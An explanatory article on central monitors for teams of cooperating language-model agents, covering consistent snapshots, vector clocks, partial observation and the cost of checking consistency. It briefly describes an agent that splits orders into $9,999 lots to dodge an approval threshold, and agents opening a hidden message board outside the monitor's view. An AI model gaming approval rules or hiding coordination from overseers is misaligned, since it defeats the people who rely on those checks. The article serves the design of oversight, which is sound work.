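# Omniscient monitors for cooperating AI agents: one observer that checks consistency and settles disputes

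## What an omniscient monitor is

An omniscient monitor is a proposed AI agent that sees the state of every other agent in a group, judges whether those states are consistent with one another, and settles conflicts between them. It is informally called a "God process". Real systems built towards this ideal see only part of the agents' states, so "central monitor" is the better term for them.

An agent's state at a given moment consists of the text it is working from, its stored memory, its plans, its commitments and its pending messages. In the widest sense, it also includes the numerical activity inside the model. States are consistent when the claims, plans or records in them, taken together, contain no contradiction. A ruling, or arbitration, is a binding decision by one party on a conflict between others. It has no effect unless something makes the agents follow it, so the design needs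 a fourth power, enforcement. The monitor may enforce rulings itself or rely on the software through which the agents act.

### Why cooperating agents contradict one another

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model agent as a large language model together with software that lets it carry out tasks on its own. The software turns the model's output into actions, such as placing an order, and feeds the results back to the model as text.

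Firms end up with several agents partly because their departments automate separately and then find that their work is connected. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with one that grants computer access and another that sets up payroll. Firms also use several agents so that each can specialise, but *Building multi-agent systems*, guidance from the AI developer Anthropic, recommends starting with a single agent. It describes teams that divided work so elaborately that their agents lost context at every handoff and spent more effort on coordinating than on the work.

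The agents lose context because of how they store what they read. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that act on the same files and databases, describes how this happens. Each agent keeps a private context, a running text that grows with every step. When the agent reads a value from outside, the value enters this text as a fixed premise, and the agent bases its next actions only on these accumulated readings. If the value later changes, the agent keeps reasoning from the old one until it reads again. Two agents can therefore hold incompatible beliefs about the same account even if neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

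Conflicts also come from choices that nobody wrote down. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, gave builders the principle that actions carry implicit decisions. Two coding agents working in parallel each choose a style and a way of handling unusual inputs, and the finished parts may not fit together. Ten months later, Yan (2026) wrote in *Multi-Agents* that such decisions had often conflicted at the time but that a lot had changed since. The earlier warning is therefore a poor guide to how often today's agents conflict, although they still work in separate contexts.

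### A shared budget of 100 units

Suppose a firm runs three agents, one for buying, one for scheduling and one for finance, and gives them a joint budget of 100 units for the week. On Monday each agent reads the balance, finds 100, and from then on keeps its own record of what is left. The buying agent orders parts for 40, the scheduling agent books contract workers for 35, and the finance agent pays an insurance bill of 30. Their records now show 60, 65 and 70 units remaining, but the firm has spent 105 and is 5 over its limit, although any two of the purchases would have fitted within the budget.

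An omniscient monitor would have seen all three plans before any money left the account. It would add them up, find that they cannot all go ahead, and then have to choose which plan to change, because the arithmetic does not settle that. It might approve the parts and the insurance, which leaves 30, and tell the scheduling agent to book fewer hours. To enforce this, the payment system would have to reject any booking above 30. The monitor would also correct the three records so that each agent starts its next task from the true balance. If it learns of the plans only after the agents have carried them out, it remains to decide which order to cancel and who bears the cost.

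Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, starts from nearly the same example. One agent can spend $45,000 and another $60,000 from a budget of $100,000. Each sees only its own part, and when both spend at once, they exceed the budget. Database researchers call this kind of error write skew. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose spending. A "meta-agent" that sees the global state checks each proposal against rules that must always hold. Only the meta-agent can change the state, so the other agents can't bypass its checks. It also logs every decision, with the reason for each refusal. Sterling proves mathematically that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, even if a model hallucinates or an attacker has manipulated it.

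The guarantee is strong because it covers only a narrow set of things. The meta-agent works through a fixed checklist and is not itself a language model. It has access to the shared record (money spent, steps completed), but not to the context of any model an agent consults while preparing a proposal. It enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. A spending limit is enough to show that two proposals conflict, but the meta-agent needs another rule, even one as simple as first come, first served, to decide which one to reject.

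An experiment in *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives some idea of how much enforcement matters. Teams of three agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, shared a limit of 20 commands per task. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands each. When Heng showed the agents the live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When the surrounding software kept the count and blocked any command past the twentieth, none did. The exact rates mean little, because this is a single-author preprint with only five runs per arrangement and one underlying model. Still, four teams went over while they could see the count, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they exceeded the limit. In an earlier round, the enforcing software made no difference because it was counting something other than the commands the teams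 were overusing, so a monitor with the power to refuse also needs to track the right quantity.

### How it differs from similar roles

An orchestrator, which assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results, is the role most easily confused with a monitor. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this centralised arrangement as one of four common ones. In the others, control runs through several levels, agents negotiate directly, or all agents read and write in a common message pool. An orchestrator has a record of its requests and the replies. In the budget case, it would have a record of requesting parts and workers, but it would have the sums only if the agents reported them. Heng argues that a manager agent therefore can't replace a component that holds the shared state, since the manager is also a model working from its own limited view. On Heng's account, orchestrators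 that do keep a team consistent do so because they hold the shared figures and every other agent reconciles with those figures. One agent can be both orchestrator and monitor, but it is then checking the outcome of its own plan.

A passive log has the opposite shortcoming, since it may contain everything but does not evaluate any of it. The three agents' logs would include all three purchases, and a person who read them on Friday would find the overspend with some effort, since agent logs are, according to Yan and colleagues, lengthy, unstructured and hard to compare. A live feed shortens the delay. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their condition, provides for "observers" that read these reports, typically to drive a dashboard for human operators. Observers see the agents' reported state but never the content of their messages. A separate coordinator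 agent makes decisions by weighing alerts against the reports, and it can have them enforced, for example by withdrawing an agent's right to speak. "State" in *ASP* covers much less than an omniscient monitor would need, since a purchasing agent can be in good working order while it tries to spend money that has already been spent.

Many systems also use a language model as a judge that grades single outputs. Sterling describes its use as a gatekeeper, where the software submits a proposed change to a model and follows its verdict. Given only the parts order, such a judge passes it because the purchase of 40 is within the budget of 100. It passes the other two purchases for the same reason. A more capable judge would do no better with the same limited information. If the designers give the judge all the plans and the true balance, and make its verdict binding, it becomes a central monitor.

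Another relative of the omniscient monitor comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and reward. In a common method for training groups of agents, a component called a critic receives what all of them observe and do, and estimates how good their joint behaviour was. The developers remove the critic before the agents go into use, and each agent then acts on its own observations. Training with such a critic might have made the buying agent spend cautiously, but the critic would no longer be there to detect that three reasonable purchases came to 105.

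### The name

The term "God process" has no established origin. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, used "God" in the 1990s for the ideal third party to a transaction, and programmers have long used "god object" as an insult for code that knows or does too much. Writing about AI agents uses similar phrases without a settled meaning. *The "Agent God"*, an undated personal blog post, uses the name for a supervising agent with wider access and authority than the agents it manages. This agent is close to the monitor, but it also orchestrates the other agents. In HackerNoon's *A single agent with access to everything is a nightmare*, the "God agent" is a lone agent with every instruction and tool packed into one prompt, so it has no group to watch.

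*The dangers of the Single Global Process* (2019) is a blog post about software in the programming language Elixir, where a "process" is a running unit of a program. It does not concern AI agents and is not the source of the name, but its warning is related. The post describes one process that holds a counter for a whole system, perhaps for billing customers. If the machines lose contact, none of them can tell whether another has shut down or is merely out of reach. A second machine may then start its own copy of the process, and the two counts diverge. A monitor whose view of the agents is meant to be authoritative would have the same problem if a second copy of it started.

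### The case for the design

The argument for an omniscient monitor rests on three premises, and they are of unequal strength.

Some conflicts are visible only when everything is checked together. In the budget case, any two purchases fit the budget, but all three exceed it. Heng gives a purely logical example in which A must equal B, B must equal C, and A must differ from C. Any two of these demands can be met together, but not all three. Heng also looked for such conflicts in 40 tasks where agents had to match terms across several technical vocabularies, and a chain of matches could end up treating two different terms as the same. A single agent that saw all the material left no such conflicts. When separate agents each handled one pair of vocabularies, hidden conflicts survived in 9 of the 40 tasks. Checks on each pair found none of them, but a check across the whole network removed them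 from all nine tasks.

This is good evidence that somebody needs a view of the whole, but weaker evidence that the observer must be omniscient. Catching the overspend takes three numbers and a limit, and the software that stopped Heng's teams at 20 commands tracked little more than a running count. The premise also leaves open how much of the agents' state one observer can collect, and whether it can recognise a contradiction in what it collects.

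Someone must also make the decisions that facts do not settle. In the budget case, the agents could learn every fact and still have three acceptable ways to drop a purchase. The need is plainer where the agents have different goals. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with one agent that keeps shelves full and another that keeps cash from sitting in unsold stock. The stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders, the stock agent marks them all as critical, and the cash agent demands a senior manager's approval for anything above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its orders into lots of $9,999. Better information would not resolve this conflict, because the agents do not disagree about any fact. But a monitor need not make the decision during the conflict, since limits can be set in advance. In a further round of Heng's experiment, fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor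 and 6 for the verifier prevented overspending as reliably as the central count had. Arbitration concerns whether a monitor can make such decisions well, and on whose priorities. Peer oversight, in which working agents check and correct one another, raises the question of whether the agents could settle such matters themselves.

The remaining premise is that one decider is simpler than many. Blanton (2026), in *Leader Election*, a university lecture on distributed systems, agrees and gives two examples: a central scheduler can put all events into a single order, and a central registry can give out unique names. Without a centre, the participants need a procedure for reaching agreement, which is harder to design. The lecture also lists three drawbacks of a centre: a single point of failure (a component whose failure stops or corrupts the whole system), trust concentrated in one place, and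 delay while everyone waits for the centre. The premise is therefore true of the basic design but may not hold once the safeguards a real monitor would need are added. That depends on what happens when the monitor fails, who checks it, and whether a protocol or a quorum (a set number of monitors that must agree) could do the same job with less trust in any one monitor.

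## Seeing the state of every agent

To find the overspend in the budget case, a monitor has to add up three records as they stood at the same moment. The parts of a distributed system run separately and communicate only by messages, which take time to arrive, so no part can read the others' records as they stood at one moment. *Distributed Snapshots*, a 1985 paper by Chandy and Lamport, starts from the fact that a process (here, an agent or the monitor) can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives.

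If all processes had perfectly synchronised clocks, each could record its state at noon and send it to the monitor. Babaoğlu and Marzullo, in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, assume that no such clocks exist. Their model also sets no limit on how long a message takes or how much faster one process runs than another. They argue that this can be realistic even when the hardware keeps regular time, because the software running on it does not. AI agents fit these assumptions well, since one step may take a second or several minutes, depending on how much the agent writes and which tools it uses. Asking the agents more often gives the monitor more recent answers, but those answers may still be inconsistent with each other.

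A firm that runs all its agents on its own software can use the cruder method of pausing them between steps, waiting until no messages are in transit, and then reading every agent's state. Every agent then has to wait for the slowest one, and the firm cannot pause agents run by its suppliers, customers or other companies. Sterling's design avoids the problem by letting only the meta-agent change the shared record. This leaves one state to read, but that state includes only what is in the record.

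### Consistent cuts

Suppose agent A holds 100 units and agent B holds none. A sends 30 to B, and the transfer takes a few seconds. Around the same time, the monitor asks both for their balances. If A answers before it sends the money and B answers after the money arrives, the monitor adds 100 and 30 and gets 130. If A answers after sending and B answers before the arrival, the monitor adds 70 and 0 and gets 70. Both agents report correctly in each case, and the true total is 100 throughout.

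The total of 70 is incomplete because the other 30 was in transit, and a monitor that counts it gets 100. This is why the global state includes the messages in transit as well as the states of the agents. No addition can correct the total of 130, because it combines a B that has received the money with an A that has not yet sent it, and the system could never have been in that state.

Computer scientists express the difference with the idea of a cut. Each agent's history is a list of events, such as sending a message, receiving one or changing its own records. A cut takes every agent's history from the start up to some point, and the point may differ from agent to agent. A cut is consistent if it contains the sending of every message whose receipt it contains. Babaoğlu and Marzullo define this through cause and effect. They write e′ → e when event e′ could have influenced event e, which is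 so in three cases:

- both events happened in the same process, and e′ came first;
- e′ is the sending of a message and e is its receipt;
- a chain of such steps leads from e′ to e.

In this notation, a consistent cut that contains e must also contain every e′ for which e′ → e, so it never includes an event while leaving out something that could have influenced it. Two events are concurrent if no chain of influence connects them in either direction, and without a common clock, nobody inside the system can establish which came first.

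An inconsistent cut can make a monitor report a problem that does not exist. Babaoğlu and Marzullo give an example with three processes that send each other requests and wait for the replies. The monitor asks each process for its state and finds process 1 waiting for process 3, process 3 for process 2, and process 2 for process 1. This looks like a deadlock, in which none of them can ever proceed. But the monitor recorded process 1's state before process 1 sent a request to process 3, and process 3's state after that request arrived. The processes were never deadlocked, and Babaoğlu and Marzullo call the result a "ghost deadlock". A monitor with the power to rule might cancel one agent's task to break this nonexistent deadlock.

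### The Chandy–Lamport snapshot

Chandy and Lamport found a way to record a consistent cut while the system keeps running. Their algorithm assumes that channels don't lose or corrupt messages, that each channel delivers messages in the order they were sent, and that every message arrives after a finite delay. The process that starts the snapshot must be able to reach every other process through a chain of channels. All processes must also follow the rules for a special message, the marker, which doesn't affect their ordinary work.

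1. Any process may begin. It records its own state and then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there.
2. A process that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so immediately. It records the channel on which the marker came as empty, and sends markers along all its own outgoing channels before any further messages.
3. A process that receives a marker after it has recorded its state looks at the channel on which the marker came. It records as in transit all messages that arrived on that channel after it recorded its own state and before the marker.
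4. Once a marker has arrived on every incoming channel, the process has finished its part and can pass its records on to whoever assembles the global state.

In the transfer example, suppose B starts a snapshot while the 30 is in transit. B records its balance of 0 and sends A a marker. When A receives the marker, it records its balance of 70, records the channel from B as empty, and sends a marker back. The 30 reaches B before this marker because A sent it earlier. B has already recorded its balance, so it records the 30 as in transit. The snapshot shows 70 at A, 0 at B and 30 in transit, for a total of 100.

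The false total of 130 cannot occur. If A records 100, it must have recorded its state before sending the money, and it also sends the marker before the money. B then receives the marker first and records its balance without the 30.

For AI agents, the surrounding software can handle the markers without involving the models. The assumptions about channels are harder to meet. Two agents that communicate by editing the same document have no ordered channel between them, and a marker sent through the firm's messaging system can't be used to tell which edits are still on their way.

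### What a snapshot proves

The recorded state may never have existed. Chandy and Lamport show this with two processes that send each other a message. The first process records its state and then sends its message. The second process then sends its message, receives the marker, and records its state. The snapshot therefore shows the second message in transit and the first not yet sent. In the actual run, the first message was sent before the second, so the system was never in that state.

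The recorded state is nonetheless a possible one. Chandy and Lamport prove that it can be reached from the state in which the snapshot began, and that the state in which the snapshot ended can be reached from it. Their proof divides all events into those that happened before their process recorded its state and those that happened after. Suppose an "after" event in one process comes directly before a "before" event in another. The first cannot have influenced the second, because any message it sent would have travelled behind a marker, and the marker would have made the receiving process record its state first. The two events can therefore be swapped, and no process could detect the difference. Repeated swaps move all the "before" events ahead of the "after" events, and the state between the two groups is the one in the snapshot.

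Such a snapshot is enough to detect conditions that stay true once they become true, which Chandy and Lamport call stable. Examples are the end of a computation and a deadlock that nobody steps in to break. If a stable condition holds in the snapshot, the monitor can rely on it still being true when the snapshot is complete and afterwards. If it does not hold in the snapshot, it was false when the snapshot began but may have become true since.

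In the budget case, the condition "the agents have spent more than 100 units" is stable as long as nobody can cancel or refund a purchase. The condition "the scheduling agent believes that 65 units remain, but the account is empty" is unstable, because the agent may check the account a moment later and correct its belief. Many of the contradictions that an omniscient monitor is supposed to catch are temporary in the same way. A monitor that relies on a single snapshot can miss such a condition because it has already passed, or report one that never held.

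### A monitor that receives every event

Instead of requesting snapshots, the monitor can have the agents report each event as it happens. Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe both arrangements, in which a single monitor process evaluates a condition on the global state. Event reports may arrive in a misleading order. If the report that B received the money reaches the monitor before the report that A sent it, the monitor again gets the false total of 130.

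The remedy is to attach a vector clock, a list with one counter for each agent, to every message and report. An agent adds one to its own counter at each event. When it receives a message, it first raises any of its counters that are lower than the message's to match. In the transfer, A's report of the sending has the counters (1, 0) and B's report of the receipt has (1, 1). If B's report comes first, the monitor can see from the 1 in A's position that it is missing an event of A's, so it holds B's report until the missing one arrives. This way, the monitor always works from consistent states.

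Snapshots create extra traffic only when the monitor requests them, but a deadlock may go unnoticed until the next one. Continuous reports delay detection only by the time a report takes to arrive, but the agents must report every event that could affect the condition.

Even complete reports do not reveal the order of concurrent events. Only what Babaoğlu and Marzullo call an "omniscient external observer" could identify the sequence of states the system passed through. A monitor inside the system has a set of possible sequences, which it can use to check whether a temporary condition *possibly* or *definitely* held. The condition possibly held if it is true at some point in at least one of the sequences, and definitely held if it is true at some point in every sequence.

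If two agents possibly edited the same file at the same time, nothing in their messages prevented it, and the firm has found a fault in how they coordinate, whether or not they actually collided. That is enough to justify a repair, but it is a poor basis for ruling against either agent. Both answers also concern the past. To establish that a temporary condition holds now, the monitor has to pause the agents while it checks.

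### The number of states to check

An agent with m events can be at m + 1 points in its history, either before the first event or after any one of them. A group of n such agents has up to (m + 1)ⁿ cuts. For 10 agents with 9 events each, that is 10¹⁰, or ten billion. A computer that checked a million cuts per second would need nearly three hours, and an eleventh agent would multiply the work by ten. Messages between the agents make some cuts inconsistent, which reduces the number to check. But Babaoğlu and Marzullo's methods for *possibly* and *definitely* take time proportional to the number of consistent global states, which can still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

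Better programming is unlikely to make detection fast for every condition. Chase and Garg (1995), in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem*, prove that detecting an arbitrary condition on the global state is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty appears even when each agent has a single event and the agents exchange no messages. Each agent is then either before or after its event, like a switch that is off or on, and every combination of switches is a consistent cut. Checking whether some cut meets a complicated condition then amounts to checking whether some setting of the switches satisfies a logical formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

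The result concerns arbitrary conditions, but many useful conditions have a structure that makes them easier to check. Chase and Garg call a condition linear if, whenever it is false, there is at least one particular agent that must move on before it can become true. "Agent 1 is waiting and agent 2 is waiting" is linear because if agent 1 is not waiting at some point in its history, no cut through that point can satisfy the condition. If it is easy to tell which agent must move, the monitor can advance that agent by one event and never return to the earlier point. With 10 agents and 9 events each, this takes at most 90 steps instead of ten billion checks.

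Chase and Garg also give an efficient method for checking whether a sum of numbers held by different agents ever fell below a fixed limit. A joint budget fits this form if the monitor counts spending as negative, so the overspend is relatively easy to detect even when refunds make it temporary. The budget case is also small, since three agents with one purchase each have only eight cuts if the monitor ignores all other events. So the count of ten billion does not rule out central monitoring, but it makes it unrealistic to collect everything and test any condition that might later seem interesting. Designers are better off deciding beforehand which conditions matter.

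### Conclusions from partial observation

So far, the monitor has received every relevant event, even if late or out of order. A real monitor also misses some events, but it can still reason about them by keeping track of every state compatible with what it has observed. Suppose it sees 30 units leave A's account but has no access to B's. Either the money is still in transit or B has it. The monitor can assert that the system holds 100 in total, because that is true in both cases, but it must leave open whether B holds 30.

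Bollig's lecture notes on checking systems while they run, *Runtime Verification* (2026), make this precise. The monitor reports "true" if a property holds in every execution compatible with its observations, "false" if it holds in none, and "?" otherwise. More observation does not always resolve a "?". Bollig compares several systems with a hidden fault. In one, a visible signal always begins two steps after the fault, so the monitor can infer what happened. In another, the signal always follows the fault but may take any length of time, so the monitor eventually detects every fault but can never rule out that one has just occurred. In a third, the system looks the same with or without the fault, so the monitor can never tell whether it occurred, however long it watches.

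*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes a case in which the missing events can partly be recovered. Three robots serve six offices, named a to f, and a rule forbids any robot to enter an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. The robots start in a, d and e, and the monitor has this information. The first robot moves from a to b while the other two move from d and e to a. The cameras record only the first robot's move. The other two robots have broken the rule, because the first was in a when they set out for that office, but the monitor sees neither violation.

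In the next step, a camera films the third robot leaving a for b. That robot had started in e, and each robot moves once per step, so it must have gone from e to a while the first robot was still there. The monitor has now established a violation that no camera recorded. It can also work out the second robot's move if office d has only one exit without a camera, but if there are several, more than one history remains possible.

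Criado and Such turned this kind of reasoning into algorithms and found that the algorithms noticeably increased the number of violations the monitor detected. They also distinguish two kinds of violation that a monitor with the power to sanction should not confuse. A violation is "identified" if the monitor has established which forbidden action the agent took, and "discovered" if it has established only that the agent broke some rule.

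They treat missing observations as normal, because observation is expensive. Traffic authorities, for example, put speed cameras only at critical places. Economists study such choices as principal-agent problems. Some actions also happen outside the area an authority controls and leave only indirect traces inside it, such as laundered money from black-market sales.

The method works well for the robots because they can only move along a corridor and the monitor has the floor plan. Nobody has a comparable list of what an AI agent with a web browser and a command line might do between two observations, so the set of compatible states is far too large to write down. A firm can shrink that set by restricting the agents. If the buying agent can spend money only through one payment system, the monitor can account for all its spending without reading its reasoning.

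### The layers of a language-model agent's state

For a language-model agent, what the monitor can read depends mainly on who runs the agent and who runs the model.

| Layer | What it contains | What a monitor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and messages | Orders, commands, file changes, messages to other agents | Everything that passes through software the firm controls |
| Pending messages | Messages that have left one agent but that the other has not yet read | The queue, if the firm runs it; otherwise only the difference between the two agents' logs |
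| Context | Instructions, earlier steps and the results of tools | The full text, if the firm runs the agent; for another firm's agent, only what that firm shares |
| Stored memory | Notes and files that last from one task to the next | The full contents, but not which parts the agent will look up next |
| Plans and written reasoning | Text the model produces on the way to an action | What the model's provider releases, which may be only a summary |
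| Commitments | What the agent has promised to do or to leave alone | Usually no separate record; the monitor has to infer them from messages and plans |
| Activations | The numerical activity inside the model | Nothing without access to the running model; with access, numbers that researchers can interpret only in part |

The context is the most valuable layer for a monitor. An ordinary language model computes its activations from the text in its context, so between two steps the context contains nearly everything that the next step will depend on. A monitor with the full context has the same evidence as the agent, but it cannot tell from the context alone what the agent will do, because that also depends on the model and, usually, on chance. Written plans help the monitor predict the agent's actions, but the model may depart from its plan, and its written reasoning may leave out what actually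 determined the action.

All these layers except the activations consist of text or records that software can copy, which makes AI agents easier to observe than human employees. But copying them requires an arrangement with whoever runs the agent. Burgess (2019), in *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems*, describes observation as a transaction in which the observed process must offer data and the observer must accept it. The observer receives only what is both offered and accepted, and only if both sides do what they promised. Burgess writes about computer systems in general, but the point applies to a group of agents from several firms. A supplier's agent may offer its order confirmations and withhold its context, and improving the monitor will not change that. Inside a single firm, the software around the model can supply the data, so the monitor does not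 need the model to report on itself.

The accepting side also has limits. Burgess uses the rule from queueing theory that a backlog grows out of control as the rate at which messages arrive approaches the rate at which the receiver can process them. Suppose ten agents each produce a message every five seconds, or two per second in total, and the monitor is a language model that needs a second to process each one. The monitor falls behind by one message every second, and after an hour it is 3,600 messages behind. It has access to everything, but its picture of the agents is increasingly out of date. The firm could run several monitors, but each would then see only some of the messages. It could also use simple software to filter the messages first, but the monitor would then see only what the filter lets through.

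The monitor also cannot rely on working out an agent's past state later from what the agents still hold. Burgess argues that a message's path through a system can be traced back if the processes recorded enough along the way, but that a process's earlier state cannot in general be reconstructed from its present one. This matters for language-model agents because the software often shortens a long context by replacing older text with a summary, which can omit evidence. Unless the full text was saved at the time, the monitor cannot establish afterwards what was in the agent's context when it placed an order.

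### Channels outside the monitor's view

All the methods for ordering events assume that the monitor has a complete list of the ways the agents can influence one another. Babaoğlu and Marzullo use the example of a steam pipe to show what can happen when the list is incomplete. One process detects that the pipe has burst, and another, further along, detects the resulting drop in pressure. Both send reports to a controller, but the pressure report arrives first, so the controller applies more heat. When the report of the burst arrives, the controller wrongly attributes the burst to the heat. Vector clocks could not have prevented this mistake, because no message had passed between the two processes. The steam connected the two events, but the system had no record of it as a channel.

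AI agents have many such connections, including shared files, web pages and people who talk to several agents. They can also create new ones. For example, agents that are supposed to work in isolation might start using a folder they can all write to as a message board.

Babaoğlu and Marzullo recommend ordering events by real time in systems with hidden channels. Accurate clocks on both sensors would have shown the controller that the burst came before the extra heat. If agents use a message board that the monitor doesn't know about, timestamps would at most reveal that their actions were suspiciously well coordinated. The monitor would still have to find the board to read what the agents had agreed there.

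## Checking whether agents are consistent

A monitor that has collected the agents' states still has to decide whether they are consistent. The word has four meanings here, and a group of agents can be consistent in one sense but not in another.

| Kind of consistency | What must hold | How the budget case fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | All the agents' claims can be true together | The agents claim that 60, 65 and 70 units remain in the same account |
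| Of records | All agents see updates in a compatible order | Each agent recorded its own purchase as the first, and no order of the three purchases allows that |
| Of plans and commitments | The agents can carry out everything they intend or have promised | The purchases need 105 units, and the account holds 100 |
| With rules | The agents' actions stay within limits that somebody has set | If the firm requires approval for any purchase above 35, the unapproved parts order of 40 breaks the rule |

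Agents' plans can still conflict after their records are corrected. If the agents write every purchase to one shared ledger and read it before each step, their claims about the balance will match. But if they had already promised their suppliers 105 units, they still cannot keep every promise. Agents can also agree about everything and break a rule together, for example if all three know that the parts order needs approval and none of them asks for it.

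The same overspend can be a conflict of plans or a breach of a rule. If the account holds only 100 units, the last payment fails. If it holds 500 but the firm has capped the week's spending at 100, all three payments go through and break the cap. The monitor can detect the first problem from the plans and the balance, but to detect the second it also needs the firm's rule in a form it can apply. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists several such needs, including limits on who may read which memory and a way to settle conflicting facts. It argues that current AI memory systems mostly optimise for other things, such as the relevance of retrieved text.

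### Three agents that agree in pairs

The strongest argument for a global view is that agents' beliefs can be logically consistent in pairs but contradictory together. Suppose the buying agent believes the parts arrive on Thursday. The scheduling agent believes that if the parts arrive on Thursday, workers are needed on Friday. The finance agent believes no workers are needed on Friday.

Any two of these beliefs can be true together:

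- p and "if p then q" are both true if the parts arrive on Thursday and the firm needs workers on Friday.
- p and not-q are both true if the parts arrive on Thursday and the firm needs nobody on Friday.
- "If p then q" and not-q are both true if the parts arrive later and the firm needs nobody on Friday.

The three claims cannot all be true, because the first two together imply q and the finance agent denies q. A monitor that compared the agents only two at a time would miss the contradiction.

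A monitor can check every group of n − 1 agents and still miss a contradiction among all n, however large n is. Suppose agent 1 believes p₁, each agent k from 2 to n − 1 believes "if pₖ₋₁ then pₖ", and agent n believes not-pₙ₋₁. These n beliefs cannot all be true, but any n − 1 of them are consistent. If agent k is left out, every remaining belief is true when the first k − 1 propositions are true and the rest are false. The same problem arises with budgets. If eleven agents each spend 10 units from a shared budget of 100, they overspend by 10, but any ten of them stay within the budget.

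But the agents could find this contradiction without an observer that sees everything. The buying agent tells the scheduling agent that the parts arrive on Thursday. The scheduling agent concludes that the firm needs workers on Friday and tells the finance agent, which notices the conflict. No agent sees all three original beliefs. In the version with n agents, n − 1 such messages are enough.

Agents can't discover the contradiction in Heng's three demands (A equals B, B equals C, A differs from C) just by passing on their conclusions about each value. Suppose each value is 0 or 1 and each demand belongs to a different agent. The agent that holds "A equals B" can't tell its neighbour anything useful about B, because its demand allows B to be either 0 or 1. The other two agents have the same problem. To find the contradiction, somebody has to combine the first two demands, derive that A equals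 C, and compare this with the third.

Database theorists have worked out when comparing agents in pairs is enough to check consistency. They treat each agent's beliefs as a table of the combinations it allows. Two tables match if they allow the same values for the subjects they share. The scheduling agent's table has three rows for (p, q): (yes, yes), (no, yes) and (no, no). The buying agent allows only "yes" for p, so the scheduling agent must delete the two rows with "no" for p to make their tables match. The remaining row has "yes" for q, which the finance agent rules out, so deleting it leaves the table empty.

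Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved the central theorem in 1983, as Atserias and Kolaitis describe in *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020). Tables that match in pairs are guaranteed to fit together as a whole if and only if the pattern of shared subjects is acyclic. *Consistency of Relations over Monoids* (2023) gives two examples. A chain, in which each table shares a subject only with its neighbours, is acyclic, but a ring of three or more tables is not. Heng's three demands form a ring. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025) explains that a fast test for acyclic patterns exists, so a designer can find out in advance which case applies.

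The argument from logic therefore gives only limited support for a global view. If the agents' shared subjects form a chain or a tree, neighbours can detect contradictions by comparing and narrowing their tables. If the subjects form a ring, some observer must combine beliefs from around the ring, but it needs only those beliefs, not the agents' entire states.

A monitor that collects every agent's view may still be unable to determine the overall state because, as Heng points out, two different global states can produce exactly the same local views. If two agents each report a payment of 30 to the insurer, they may have made two payments or both reported the same one. Their reports are consistent either way, but the firm's total spending differs by 30. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor needs information that neither report contains, such as a payment number.

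### The cost of checking everything together

A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950. Checking all beliefs together can take far longer than checking them pair by pair, because k yes-or-no questions have 2ᵏ possible combinations of answers, as with the switches in Chase and Garg's proof.

Checking joint consistency is hard even when every belief is simple. Atserias and Kolaitis cite a 1980 proof by Honeyman, Ladner and Yannakakis that the problem is NP-complete even if each table covers only two subjects. Suppose a firm has 30 jobs and three time slots, and the agents hold rules of the form "these two jobs cannot share a slot". Any two such rules are compatible, but all of them together may not be. A program that checked every way of assigning jobs to slots would have to try 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, assignments. At a million per second,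 this would take six and a half years.

That is the worst case for a crude method. Practical programs rule out many assignments at once and often finish quickly. Atserias and Kolaitis also note that if the pattern of tables is fixed, the time needed to check ordinary tables grows only polynomially with their size.

Tables that contain counts are harder to check. Suppose one agent reports the number of orders by supplier and month, another by month and department, and a third by department and supplier. The monitor must determine whether a single set of orders could have produced all three reports. This problem is NP-complete even with only three tables, because the tables form a ring. The monitor can solve it efficiently when there are only two reports.

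### Probabilities from separate specialists

The results on tables assume that somebody has turned the agents' beliefs into exact statements. Language-model agents usually express beliefs in prose, and often attach a degree of confidence to them. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies systems in which several models each estimate the probability of one part of a question. In one example, four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest IPO of a US AI startup in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50.

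Kotawala measures this inconsistency as the distance between the combined estimates and the nearest set of estimates that obeys the laws of probability. For m outcomes of which exactly one must happen, this distance is typically |sum − 1|/√m, where sum is the total of the estimates. In the example, it is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Kotawala also proves that if a constraint links one part to another, some estimates can be consistent within each part but inconsistent as a whole.

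In the main experiment, Kotawala divided linked questions at random among four mid-range models. Their combined estimates were inconsistent in 94% of the groups where the probabilities had to add up to 1. The share was lower for simpler links, falling to 33% for questions of the form "both A and B". A panel of stronger models was inconsistent in 98% of the groups that had to add up to 1, but the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Many of the discrepancies were small, and only 26% of the stronger panel's cases had a distance above 0.1.

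Having another language model combine the estimates reduced the average distance from 0.214 to 0.028 on a set of 100 questions, but made 7 of them worse. A short calculation removed the inconsistency completely in about a millisecond. In the flotation example, the calculation would subtract an equal share of the excess, 0.375, from each estimate, as long as none fell below zero.

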